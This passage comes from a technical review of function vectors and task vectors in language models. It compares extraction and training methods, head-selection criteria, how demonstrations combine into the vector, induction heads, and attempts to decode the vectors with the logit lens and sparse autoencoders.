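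| Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| I2CL | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| State Vector | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| Linear Task Vector | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

Here the task vector clearly beats the function vector, which barely improves on the query alone. The tasks probably explain part of this. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model doesn't have to work out that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A vector that mainly conveys the kind of answer would not help on this test. Their results also fit the weak effect on film reviews in GPT-J. Neither 2023 method comes near the accuracy of real demonstrations on these datasets, a much weaker result than the 80–90% on simple word tasks.

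### Training a vector instead of extracting one

Yang and colleagues object that both methods depend on how well the model happens to represent the task. They add that scoring heads one at a time ignores how the heads affect each other, which is close to the problem that Vaidvanathan and colleagues analysed. Their alternative is to start with an arbitrary vector θ, add it to the hidden state of a query, and adjust it by gradient descent so that the correct answer y becomes more likely. The quantity they minimise is:

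−log P(y | x, θ)

Training changes only the vector θ and leaves the model's weights fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven datasets, the trained vector beat both 2023 methods at every layer. When inserted early in the model, it matched or beat a prompt with eight demonstrations. Adding it to a prompt that already had eight demonstrations raised accuracy further, but adding the extracted vectors did not.

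This result is compatible with the prediction that a vector cannot do more than a good prompt. Training gives the vector information from labelled examples that the eight-demonstration prompt does not contain, and those eight demonstrations may not be the best prompt. The experiment shows that a single vector can make the later layers perform better than the model's own vector does. It gives little evidence about what the model computes when it reads demonstrations, because no prompt produced the trained vector.

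### Matching the model's own predictions

Kwon and colleagues propose judging a vector by whether it makes the model predict the same things as the demonstrations would, including its degree of confidence. Accuracy misses much of this. Two vectors can both lead to "positive", one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%. Their measure is:

d = average over queries x of KL(P(· | x, demonstrations) ‖ P(· | x, vector))

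KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Computing d requires only the model's predictions with and without the demonstrations, not the correct answers.

They computed d for four existing extraction methods on four datasets and two models, with 20 random sets of demonstrations. Accuracy was generally higher when d was smaller, and most of the correlations had an absolute value above 0.6. This is partly expected, because demonstrations give high accuracy on these datasets, so a vector that closely imitates their effect will too.

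The Linear Task Vector is their attempt to make d small. For each of 256 unlabelled queries, they record the last hidden state with and without demonstrations. They then use regression to find a matrix W that predicts the difference from the state without demonstrations:

W · h(query only) ≈ h(with demonstrations) − h(query only)

For a new query, the model computes W · h and adds it to h. The method had the highest average accuracy on all five models. The 9.2% improvement reported in the abstract is its lead over the next-best method on LLaMA-2-13B; on LLaMA-3.1-8B the lead was 4.7 points.

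Unlike the 2023 vectors, this one changes with every query, so the task is really recorded in the matrix W, which has nearly 17 million entries when a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The method also works at the model's final layer, where only the output layer is left to run, so it can't trigger a procedure in later layers the way a function vector is supposed to. It scores best in the comparison, but it is the least informative about whether the model represents a task compactly and then acts on it.

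Matching the model's predictions also means copying its mistakes. Kwon and colleagues transferred vectors from Qwen-2.5-72B to the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, which raised the small model's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%. But accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2% on TREC, a question-classification dataset, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one even with demonstrations.

### Measuring what is unusual about a head

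The causal search needs many runs and a set of shuffled prompts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replace this search with a comparison against ordinary text. They predict what a head does on average, which they call a mean field, by estimating how strongly the head attends from one vocabulary item to another across a body of text and what it usually copies from each.

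For prompts that end in a colon, they take a head's average output at that colon on the task's prompts and subtract the output that the mean field predicts for a colon:

rₗⱼ = (average output on the task's prompts) − (predicted output for a colon in ordinary text)

A large rₗⱼ means that a head's output on these prompts differs greatly from its usual output after a colon. This method ranks the heads by the size of rₗⱼ and selects the top ten, which takes one run per prompt and no patching. It can then sum either the selected heads' average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, or their deviations rₗⱼ.

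The table shows accuracy on held-out queries in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, for each combination of the two ways of choosing heads and the two ways of building the vector.

| Task | Causal search, plain averages | Causal search, deviations | Mean field, plain averages | Mean field, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
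| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

With heads from the causal search, subtracting the ordinary behaviour helped on five tasks and changed nothing on capitals. This suggests that the plain sum contains generic material that interferes with the task. With heads from the mean field, subtraction did not help and sometimes hurt slightly, though most of those losses are within the margin of error. The mean field failed completely on capitals and currencies, so a head's unusual behaviour is not a reliable guide to whether it carries the task.

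### Whether the methods find the same heads

In Gemma-2-2B, the causal search and the mean-field method agreed on only two or three of ten heads per task. The causal heads were in layers 12 to 15, and the mean-field heads were mostly in layers 6 to 9. Both sets of heads still produced working vectors for antonyms and the past tense. In GPT-J, the two methods shared four to seven of the ten heads, and Adler and colleagues found that the methods tied in accuracy on every task considered.

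Selecting heads by other criteria gives different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared heads chosen by AIE with heads whose output stays similar when the same concept appears in a different prompt format. The overlap between the top 20 of each was close to zero. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another group, which it calls lexical task heads, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found them largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads.

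Ranking heads by the highest AIE also leaves out those that suppress the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tested the direction of each head's effect in models of 410 million to 1.4 billion weights and found that some heads supported the answer while others suppressed it. A sum of the most helpful heads therefore does not fully describe the heads' combined effect in a normal run.

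Several different sums can make the later layers do the same thing, so it is safer to call a function vector one sufficient signal for the task than the model's representation of the task. A strict version of the key analogy, in which each program has one key, doesn't fit this well, but Chollet's continuous space of programs would allow many nearby keys to work.

Papers also differ in smaller choices, which makes their scores hard to compare. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds a function vector from a single prompt instead of an average over many, then searches a range of layers and scales for the best accuracy. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) sums the outputs of the top 3% of heads under its own criteria and inserts the result halfway through the model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026)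 averages hidden states over 15 to 30 late positions in a long sequence, by which point the examples have largely determined the task.

### Which models researchers have tested

The later studies mostly stay within the size range of the 2023 papers. Yang and colleagues used eight models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. The five main models in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues have 7 to 13 billion weights, and the newest is Qwen-3-8B.

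The method can break down on small models. When Adler and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small with the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city on all 120 held-out queries, but almost never the right one. The vector conveyed the kind of answer without getting the model to look up the particular country's capital.

Nobody appears to have published a test of either procedure on a 2026 frontier model. If a model's weights are private, only the company that owns it could run such a test.

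## How the vector forms from the examples in the prompt

To see what goes into a function vector, Todd and colleagues looked at where the ten chosen heads in GPT-J attend at the last token of a prompt. These heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, so in "hot → cold, up → down, big →" they would attend mainly to "cold" and "down".

The word "cold" alone isn't enough to identify the task, because it could also be the answer in a translation exercise or a list of synonyms. The heads can pick up information about opposites from the hidden state of "cold" only if earlier layers have already added something about "hot" or about how the two words relate.

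### From each demonstration to the last token

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this path in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming a person's sport. They cut connections between tokens. To cut the one from "cold" to the last arrow, for example, they replaced the information "cold" would normally pass with what its position would have held in a prompt of random words. If the model still does the task with most connections cut, the remaining ones are enough to explain its behaviour.

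They began with a simple scheme in which the demonstrations never interact. Each input feeds its own output, and the outputs and the query feed the last token. This kept at least 85% of the model's normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities. Restoring some links between demonstrations, mostly from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output, brought every task to at least 90% with ten demonstrations. The same connections were sufficient in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

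Information passes between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the layers, and to the last token mostly in the middle and upper layers. Function-vector heads work in the later stage, mainly carrying information from the demonstrations' outputs to the last token.

Bakalova and colleagues then swapped the content of those later links. Content from other correct country–capital pairs didn't hurt performance, so the last token doesn't depend on the particular words. Content from mismatched pairs, such as "France → London", broke performance on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming a person's sport, accuracy stayed above 90% of normal even when the demonstrations gave the wrong sports. The model only needed to see people paired with sports, which looks much more like recognising a familiar task than learning one from data.

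### How the demonstrations add up

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which Bakalova co-wrote, measures what each demonstration contributes. For a prompt with n demonstrations, it blocks attention so that the last token can see only one of them and the query, and then sums the outputs of the function-vector heads. This gives a small vector vᵢ for each demonstration. The next step is to find weights that rebuild the vector of the full prompt:

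v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The same weights are used for a whole batch of prompts, so w₂ describes the typical contribution of the second position, whichever demonstration is there. In Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. When added to zero-shot prompts, they recovered most of the real vectors' effect.

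An attention head's output is a weighted sum, so the contributions of demonstrations that never interact should add up roughly in this way. The sum also worked when the demonstrations did interact, and one set of weights fitted many prompts. These results are more informative, though demonstrations of the same task probably produce similar vectors, which makes a good fit easier to get.

### Why some demonstrations count for more

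On ordinary tasks, function-vector heads attend most to the last demonstrations in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests whether content also matters, using prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one task. In a past-tense prompt, "put → put" also fits copying, whereas "walk → walked" does not. The heads attended more to the unambiguous demonstrations, even when the experiment stopped information from passing between demonstrations.

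A head sets its attention by matching a vector from the current token against a vector from each earlier token, called that token's key. When the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones in other prompts, the heads no longer preferred the unambiguous demonstrations. So the keys of "walk → walked" and "put → put" must already differ in a way that reflects how informative each pair is.

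Exchange of information between the demonstrations strengthens the preference for unambiguous ones. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention without the exchange and 61% with it. An equal share would be 30%, so nearly all of the preference in that case came from the exchange. On ordinary tasks, the exchange instead spread attention more evenly and reduced the bias towards recent demonstrations.

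Bakalova and colleagues measured how much this matters for the model's answers, using past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous:

| Connections left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| No links between demonstrations | 56% |
| Links between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs added | 68% |
| A wider set of links added, including some through the separators | 89.9% |

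When a prompt mixes ambiguous examples such as "put → put" with clear ones such as "walk → walked", the model evidently has to process the clear examples alongside the ambiguous ones before the clear ones can outweigh them. Replacing the information from the clear examples with versions from entirely clear prompts caused a large drop. Replacing the information from the ambiguous examples with versions from entirely ambiguous prompts changed little, which suggests that the clear examples don't work by leading the model to reinterpret "put → put" as a past tense.

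The exchange could improve the vector by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to, or by changing what they copy from each one. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separates the two by building the function vector in four ways, taking the attention pattern and the copied content each from a run with exchange or a run without it. With made-up accuracies, the design looks like this:

| | Content without exchange | Content with exchange |
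|---|---|---|
| **Attention pattern without exchange** | 40% | 45% |
| **Attention pattern with exchange** | 60% | 70% |

The total gain is 30 points. To divide it fairly, the method averages the gain from each change over both orders in which one could make the changes:

- attention pattern: ½(60 − 40) + ½(70 − 45) = 22.5 points
- copied content: ½(45 − 40) + ½(70 − 60) = 7.5 points

In the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families, changes to the attention pattern usually had a larger effect on the vector than changes to the copied content, and they improved it more consistently. Changes to the copied content sometimes improved the vector and sometimes made it worse. So the exchange improves the vector mainly by changing how much each demonstration counts.

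This differs from a popular mathematical account of in-context learning. In studies of small transformers that fit linear rules, a single simplified attention head can make the prediction

ŷ = η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is a constant and xᵢ · x measures the similarity between a demonstration's input and the query x. Demonstrations that resemble the query count for more. Bakalova and colleagues tested for this by replacing the vectors that determine attention to the outputs with ones from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the heads weren't favouring demonstrations that resembled the query. Earlier work on classifying texts had suggested that similarity does matter there, and the two kinds of task may work differently.

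The query still has some effect. On most ambiguous tasks, computing the last token's matching vector from a prompt with a different query reduced the heads' total attention to the demonstrations. Computing it from a prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task shifted attention towards the ambiguous examples and damaged the vector more. On ambiguous capitalisation tasks the effects of these two changes were swapped, and on ordinary tasks there was no consistent pattern.

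### When the vector appears

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether a model builds up its task representation steadily as it reads the examples. They extracted hidden states from different tokens, after different numbers of demonstrations, and patched them into zero-shot prompts. Their prompts used the same "Q:" and "A:" format as those of Todd and colleagues. They ran these tests on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and found similar results in Qwen3 models.

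The vector at the colon just before the answer improved with more demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, it improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the full prompt. The other two tasks involved counting the colours or the fruit in a short list. On these, the model got much better with more demonstrations, but even after 32 of them the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy.

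Patching at the other formatting tokens, such as "Q" and the line break before "A", usually had almost no effect. Yet once the model had read one complete demonstration, a simple classifier could tell which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained from the hidden states at nearly all of these tokens, even for tasks with the same vocabulary. So the hidden states carry information about the task throughout the prompt, but a state that can make the model do the task generally appears just before an answer, although states from the colon after "Q" partly worked when patched in at the colon before the answer.

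The model probably assembles the vector afresh from the demonstrations each time it needs an answer. Bakalova and colleagues found that, on ordinary tasks, cutting the connections that ran through earlier separators did little harm, so the state at one separator is probably not a revised version of the state at the previous one. Ambiguous prompts are a partial exception, because their separators did carry useful information.

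Li and colleagues also asked for longer answers, such as the opposites of three words. On some of these tasks the patched vector produced the whole answer, but on others it produced only the first item. This limit was clearest when each item required a different operation, as the vector then covered only the first. Vectors for the later operations appeared at the commas before them. Patching the commas alone didn't restore the whole task, so Li and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the representation over the colon and the commas.

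These experiments patch one token at one layer, so they can miss a representation that the model spreads over several layers.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before anyone had described function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, a different kind of attention head. When the text "A B C A B" reaches the second B, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first B and makes the model more likely to output C again. In a prompt with demonstrations, such as "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the same behavior would make the head attend to "cold" and "down", the tokens after the earlier arrows. But copying either one would give the wrong answer. Todd and colleagues noticed that their ten heads resembled induction heads, but not all ten behaved like induction heads on other repeated text.

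Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head on induction by how strongly it attended to the right token when a random sequence repeated, and on its function-vector role using Todd and colleagues' patching method. The top 2% of heads on the two measures did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Even so, heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure.

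This correlation complicates ablation, which disables parts of a model, because removing the best induction heads may also remove heads that partly carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment twice, replacing the outputs of 1 to 20% of heads with averages. The first time, they disabled the highest-scoring heads of one kind. The second time, they did the same but spared any head in the top 2% on the other measure. They tested each model with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

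| Heads removed | Without the safeguard | Sparing the top heads of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | The largest loss of accuracy | Still a large loss, and a wider gap in bigger models |
| Induction heads | A smaller loss, but worse than removing random heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion weights |

In the smallest model, function-vector heads and induction heads mattered about equally. The result for function-vector heads is less surprising than it looks, because the scoring method selects them for their ability to restore correct answers. Testing on separate tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the tasks are of the same general type. The result for induction heads is more informative because it suggests that much of the harm in earlier ablations came from heads that did both jobs.

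Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning differently in 2022, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. A head can therefore help a model continue a long document without helping much on a prompt of word pairs.

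### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads. These timings are approximate because they come from only eight checkpoints per model.

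Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations for the link between induction and function-vector heads. Some heads may first learn to copy by induction and later develop the more abstract function. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with some other mechanism, with its induction score falling as its attention becomes more varied. They lean towards the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance.

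The ablations and snapshots cannot show that induction heads have to come first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that removing a head after training shows only that the finished model depends on it. To test whether the head's formation caused an ability, researchers have to change the training.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch, but left out of its training signal every token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the signal. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

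The altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. On 34 such tasks, such as naming capitals, it averaged 19.5% with five demonstrations, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the demonstrations by chance. When Şahin and colleagues ruled this out, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The ability appeared at about the same point in training in both models, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered.

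The altered model therefore developed function-vector heads without the sudden burst of induction heads. But some weak induction behaviour survived and may still have helped. Accuracy was low in both models, and the main comparison used only one training run of each, though a larger pair with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

### Task vectors in transformers trained from scratch

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Lin and colleagues (not the group that trained its vectors by gradient descent) looked for task vectors in tiny transformers. Their basic model had three layers and learned only linear problems of the kind that Garg and colleagues used, y = w · x. With an extracted vector in place of the examples, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions made without any information about w.

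These vectors appeared only when the output directly followed the input and the prompt began with a placeholder token, where the researchers could later insert a vector. They found no task vector when an extra token separated input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. They guess that a model trained on ordinary text uses the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarise the task, whereas a tiny model can rely on the fixed positions of inputs and outputs.

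In the three-layer model the vector was clearest after the second layer, but deeper models tended to spread the information over several layers. An eight-layer model did the task well from examples, yet predictions from its extracted vector were hardly better than random guesses. So a transformer can learn in context without forming a compact task vector. The vectors were clearest just before extra examples stopped improving the model's predictions, around the fourth example in some settings, and became less distinct after that.

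Yang and colleagues could produce a strong vector by rewarding it in training:

total loss = error with the examples + error with only the query and the vector

With this added term, the eight-layer model's vector performed almost as well as the full set of examples, but only when placed in a middle or late layer. The model's ordinary in-context learning was no worse, and the model did as well or better on prompts unlike those in training, for instance when the task changed partway through. A transformer can thus easily learn to form a strong vector, but ordinary training on these problems doesn't guarantee that it will.

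### An address or an estimate?

The vector is a sum of contributions from all the demonstrations, with the informative ones weighted more heavily, and it usually improves as demonstrations are added. This looks like accumulating evidence. If the prompt simply selected the address of a stored program, one clear demonstration should be enough.

But a model can also accumulate evidence about which stored task it faces, as in the formula from Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues. A later section discusses the idea that task vectors record the model's beliefs about the task. The ambiguous prompts fit this account well, because copying and the past tense are both familiar from ordinary text. The sports task fits even better, since the model still gave the right answers when the examples had wrong pairings.

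The linear problems are harder to explain in this way, because each w is new. But Yang and colleagues drew every w from around one of six centres, so a vector that recorded only the right centre would already reduce the error. The remaining error would be six times the variance around each centre, which is 1.5 with the variance they state, or about 0.375 with the smaller variance that their baseline of 1.2 implies. The measured error of 0.25 is below both, so the vector must be partly an estimate of the individual w, at least in these small networks.

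## What the vector contains and how the model acts on it

The vector that the demonstrations produce might contain the method for finding opposites, such as turning "big" into "small", or it might only identify a procedure stored in the weights of the later layers.

### A reference to a function

In many programming languages, a programmer can treat a function as a value, writing f = opposite and later calling f("big"). The variable f holds a short reference to the code for finding opposites, not the code itself. Todd and colleagues named their vectors after this idea. They think that transformers trained on ordinary text develop a rudimentary form of function reference, and that adding the vector triggers a procedure in the later layers.

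Their main evidence comes from adding the same vector at different depths. The vector works best when added in the early and middle layers, and its effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. The largest models showed the strongest effects and the sharpest drops.

The drop shows that the middle layers must process the vector before it can work. A vector added near the end still reaches the output layer, so if it worked by directly raising the scores of the right words, it should also work there.

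Part of the drop could come from the size of the hidden states, which usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed size changes a late state less than an early one. But that alone would predict a gradual decline, and Todd and colleagues found a steep one. The result also doesn't show what the middle layers do. They might compute an opposite in several steps, or they might retrieve the word "big" from the query and apply a very simple operation to it.

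### Why opposites rule out a fixed offset

The simplest such operation would be to add a fixed offset, as in word2vec. Todd and colleagues point out that no offset can turn words into their opposites, because the relation runs both ways:

big + v = small

small + v = big

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and "big" and "small" have the same vector.

This proof assumes exact equality, but word2vec's sums only land near the right word. If each equation can be off by up to ε, the offset can be no longer than ε and the two words no more than 2ε apart. The method would then work only for opposites about as close together as its own error.

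The same reasoning applies to any relation that runs in a circle. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Sunday back to Sunday, so an offset v for the next day would have to satisfy 7v = 0, which means v would have to be zero. Yet a single function vector per relation handled such cases in GPT-J. Given "Sunday" without a vector, the model repeated "Sunday". With the vector for "next item" it answered "Monday", and with the vector for "previous item" it answered "Saturday". Given "z", it answered "a" with the first vector and "y" with the second.

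So a function vector is not an offset between fixed word vectors. The argument does not show how the later layers get from "big" to "small", which they could do with either a table of memorised pairs or a general method.

### Reading the vector as words

Todd and colleagues also applied the logit lens directly to each GPT-J function vector and listed the top words. To test whether those words were enough to make a working vector, they kept only the probabilities of the top 100 words and searched for a new vector that gave the same probabilities when decoded. The match was almost exact, so any accuracy the new vector lost must have depended on something outside those 100 words. They also repeated the search with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

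| Task | Top words in the vector | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | "masc", "embr", "è" and stray symbols | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
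| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the top words decoded from the vector are answers of the right kind. The antonym vector gives words that suggest reversal, and the French vector gives fragments. Whether the words are readable is a poor guide to whether a vector works. The vector for judging film reviews decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the one for naming an athlete's sport decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer", but neither had much effect in GPT-J. The French vector produced the right translation 44.7% of the time, even though its decoded words are unreadable.

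The vectors rebuilt from 100 words failed almost completely on antonyms, capitalisation and French. Capital cities were the exception, at 58.1%. Much of that score may come from the vector making the names of well-known capitals more likely in general.

The results for the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret. The output layer computes some 50,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matched every score exactly would have to point in nearly the same direction as the original. High accuracy would therefore mostly show that the search had recovered the original vector. The 4.8% is more informative than the 39.6% on antonyms, which does not mean that a list of words is enough to specify the task.

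Todd and colleagues also measured which words gain the most log probability when the vector is added. With the capitals vector and the query "South Africa", the first piece of "Pretoria" gained 4.7, and pieces of other South African city names came close behind. "London", which ranks high in the vector itself, gained only 1.3. With the antonym vector and the query "static", the biggest gains went to words such as "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic". Even when the French vector failed to produce the right translation of "wolf", the first piece of "loup" gained more than any other token. Because the same vector favours different words for different queries, the later layers must be combining it with the query.

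### When the procedure is an addition

For some tasks, that combination may be very simple. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to follow a prompt through the 24-layer GPT2-Medium. The prompt gave the capital of Somalia as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In layers 15 to 18, the top word was "Poland". From layer 19 on, it was "Warsaw".

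The change came from the feed-forward block at layer 19, which added a vector to the hidden state. Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and tested it on nonsense prompts, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Normally the model continues the pattern with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward blocks with the saved vector, the model's top word became "Beijing". The vector came from one question about Poland, and nothing in the new prompt had to do with capitals.

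On average, the intervention moved the right capital city from about tenth place in the model's ranking to about third. It put the right answer first in 21.3% of cases for capital cities, 53.5% for capitalising a word and 7.8% for the past tense. For capital cities, it had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak associations between some countries and their capitals. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case.

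This does not contradict the argument about opposites, because a country's capital, a capitalised word and a past tense are all one-way relations. The feed-forward vectors work late in the model and have little effect early on, while function vectors do the opposite. The two could be stages of one process, in which a function vector in the middle layers leads a later feed-forward block to add the right offset. For capital cities, the procedure that the function vector triggers would then be choosing one stored vector and adding it. Neither paper tested this link, and their main experiments used different models.

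The mechanism has clear limits:

- It did not appear for relations that are not one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues tried matching animals to categories, people to nationalities and countries to official languages. On these tasks the query word never rose to the top in the middle layers, as "Poland" had. Noun plurals are one-to-one, but they too showed little sign of it.
- It was weaker in GPT-J. The procedure worked well there for capitalisation but gave only small gains on capitals and the past tense.
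- It seems to play no part when the answer is already in the prompt. If the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared by layer 16 without a "Poland" stage before it.

One experiment tested the role of feed-forward blocks by removing them from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. The model had to name an object's colour, either by capitalising the colour word or by copying it unchanged from the prompt. Removing 24 blocks lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word, but by only 17 points when it could copy it. Feed-forward blocks evidently matter most when the model has to produce something that the prompt does not contain.

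### Vectors that work where the logit lens finds nothing

If a task vector starts a long computation, the answer may not be visible at the point where the vector is inserted. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint by the independent researcher Nadaf (2026), tested a related idea. Nadaf expected vectors to fail on tasks where the logit lens could not find the answer in any layer, but the results were mostly the opposite.

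The study covered 12 tasks in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf built each vector by subtracting the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them, which is closer to the method of Hendel and colleagues than to a sum of attention head outputs. Each vector's accuracy is the best found across all layers and several strengths. Nadaf counted a vector as working if its accuracy was above 10%, and an answer as readable if the logit lens put its first token among the top ten more than 10% of the time.

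| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lens finds the answer** | 58 | 3 |
| **Lens does not find the answer** | 10 | 1 |

The figures are counts of task-model combinations, of which there are 72. In the most striking of the ten cases, naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vector gave 88.0% accuracy while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

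The lens readings in this table come from runs without the vector, so they show whether the answer was already visible without it. Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, and for capitals in Llama it still found the answer at most 7.8% of the time. This is odd, because at the last layer the logit lens is the same as the model's own output. If the model gives the right capital 88% of the time, the lens should find it there too.

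The most likely explanation is that the two scores measure different things. A vector succeeds if the right answer appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens (up to five for capitals), while the lens score counts only the next token. If the model writes "the city of Paris", the vector succeeds but the lens score counts a miss. Some of the gap may therefore reflect when the model gives its answer rather than a computation that the lens cannot detect.

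Mistral's results would fit this too. On the task of naming objects' colours, adding the vector to the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%, as would happen if the vector made the model answer straight away. Nadaf instead proposes that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the hidden state, whereas those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process that state. Scoring both measures on the same tokens would help to decide between the two explanations.

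Nadaf tested whether a better way of reading the hidden state would find the missing answers. The tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, helped in only one of 14 cases (a slightly different count from the ten above). A small neural network trained to read the answer from the hidden state succeeded in five of the ten. As a check, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled labels. On object colours, the original network put the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time, but the shuffled one did at least as well, because both had learned which colours are common.

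The vectors were also hard to read. Right answers made up only about 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 words, on average, even for tasks such as plurals where the vector was over 90% accurate. Nadaf presents this as an extension of the earlier decoding test, but in that test the GPT-J vector for plurals gave a list of plural nouns. The results may differ because Nadaf's vectors include everything that the demonstrations changed. A vector could also be unreadable because it contains a lot of irrelevant material, so unreadability does not prove that it contains a computational instruction.

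### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to take a vector apart without assuming that its parts are words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most f values are zero for any one state. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

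Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this method mainly to Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. Passing a task vector straight through the autoencoder typically activated more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector was less effective. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on individual states.

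They therefore adjusted the feature strengths by gradient descent. At each step, they rebuilt the vector from its features, added it to prompts without demonstrations, and measured how badly the model did on the task. The quantity to minimise was

task loss + λ · (sum of the absolute feature strengths)

The second term pushes unhelpful features towards zero. Across several models, including Gemma 2 and Phi-3, this removed 50 to 80% of the active features and largely kept the vector's effect.

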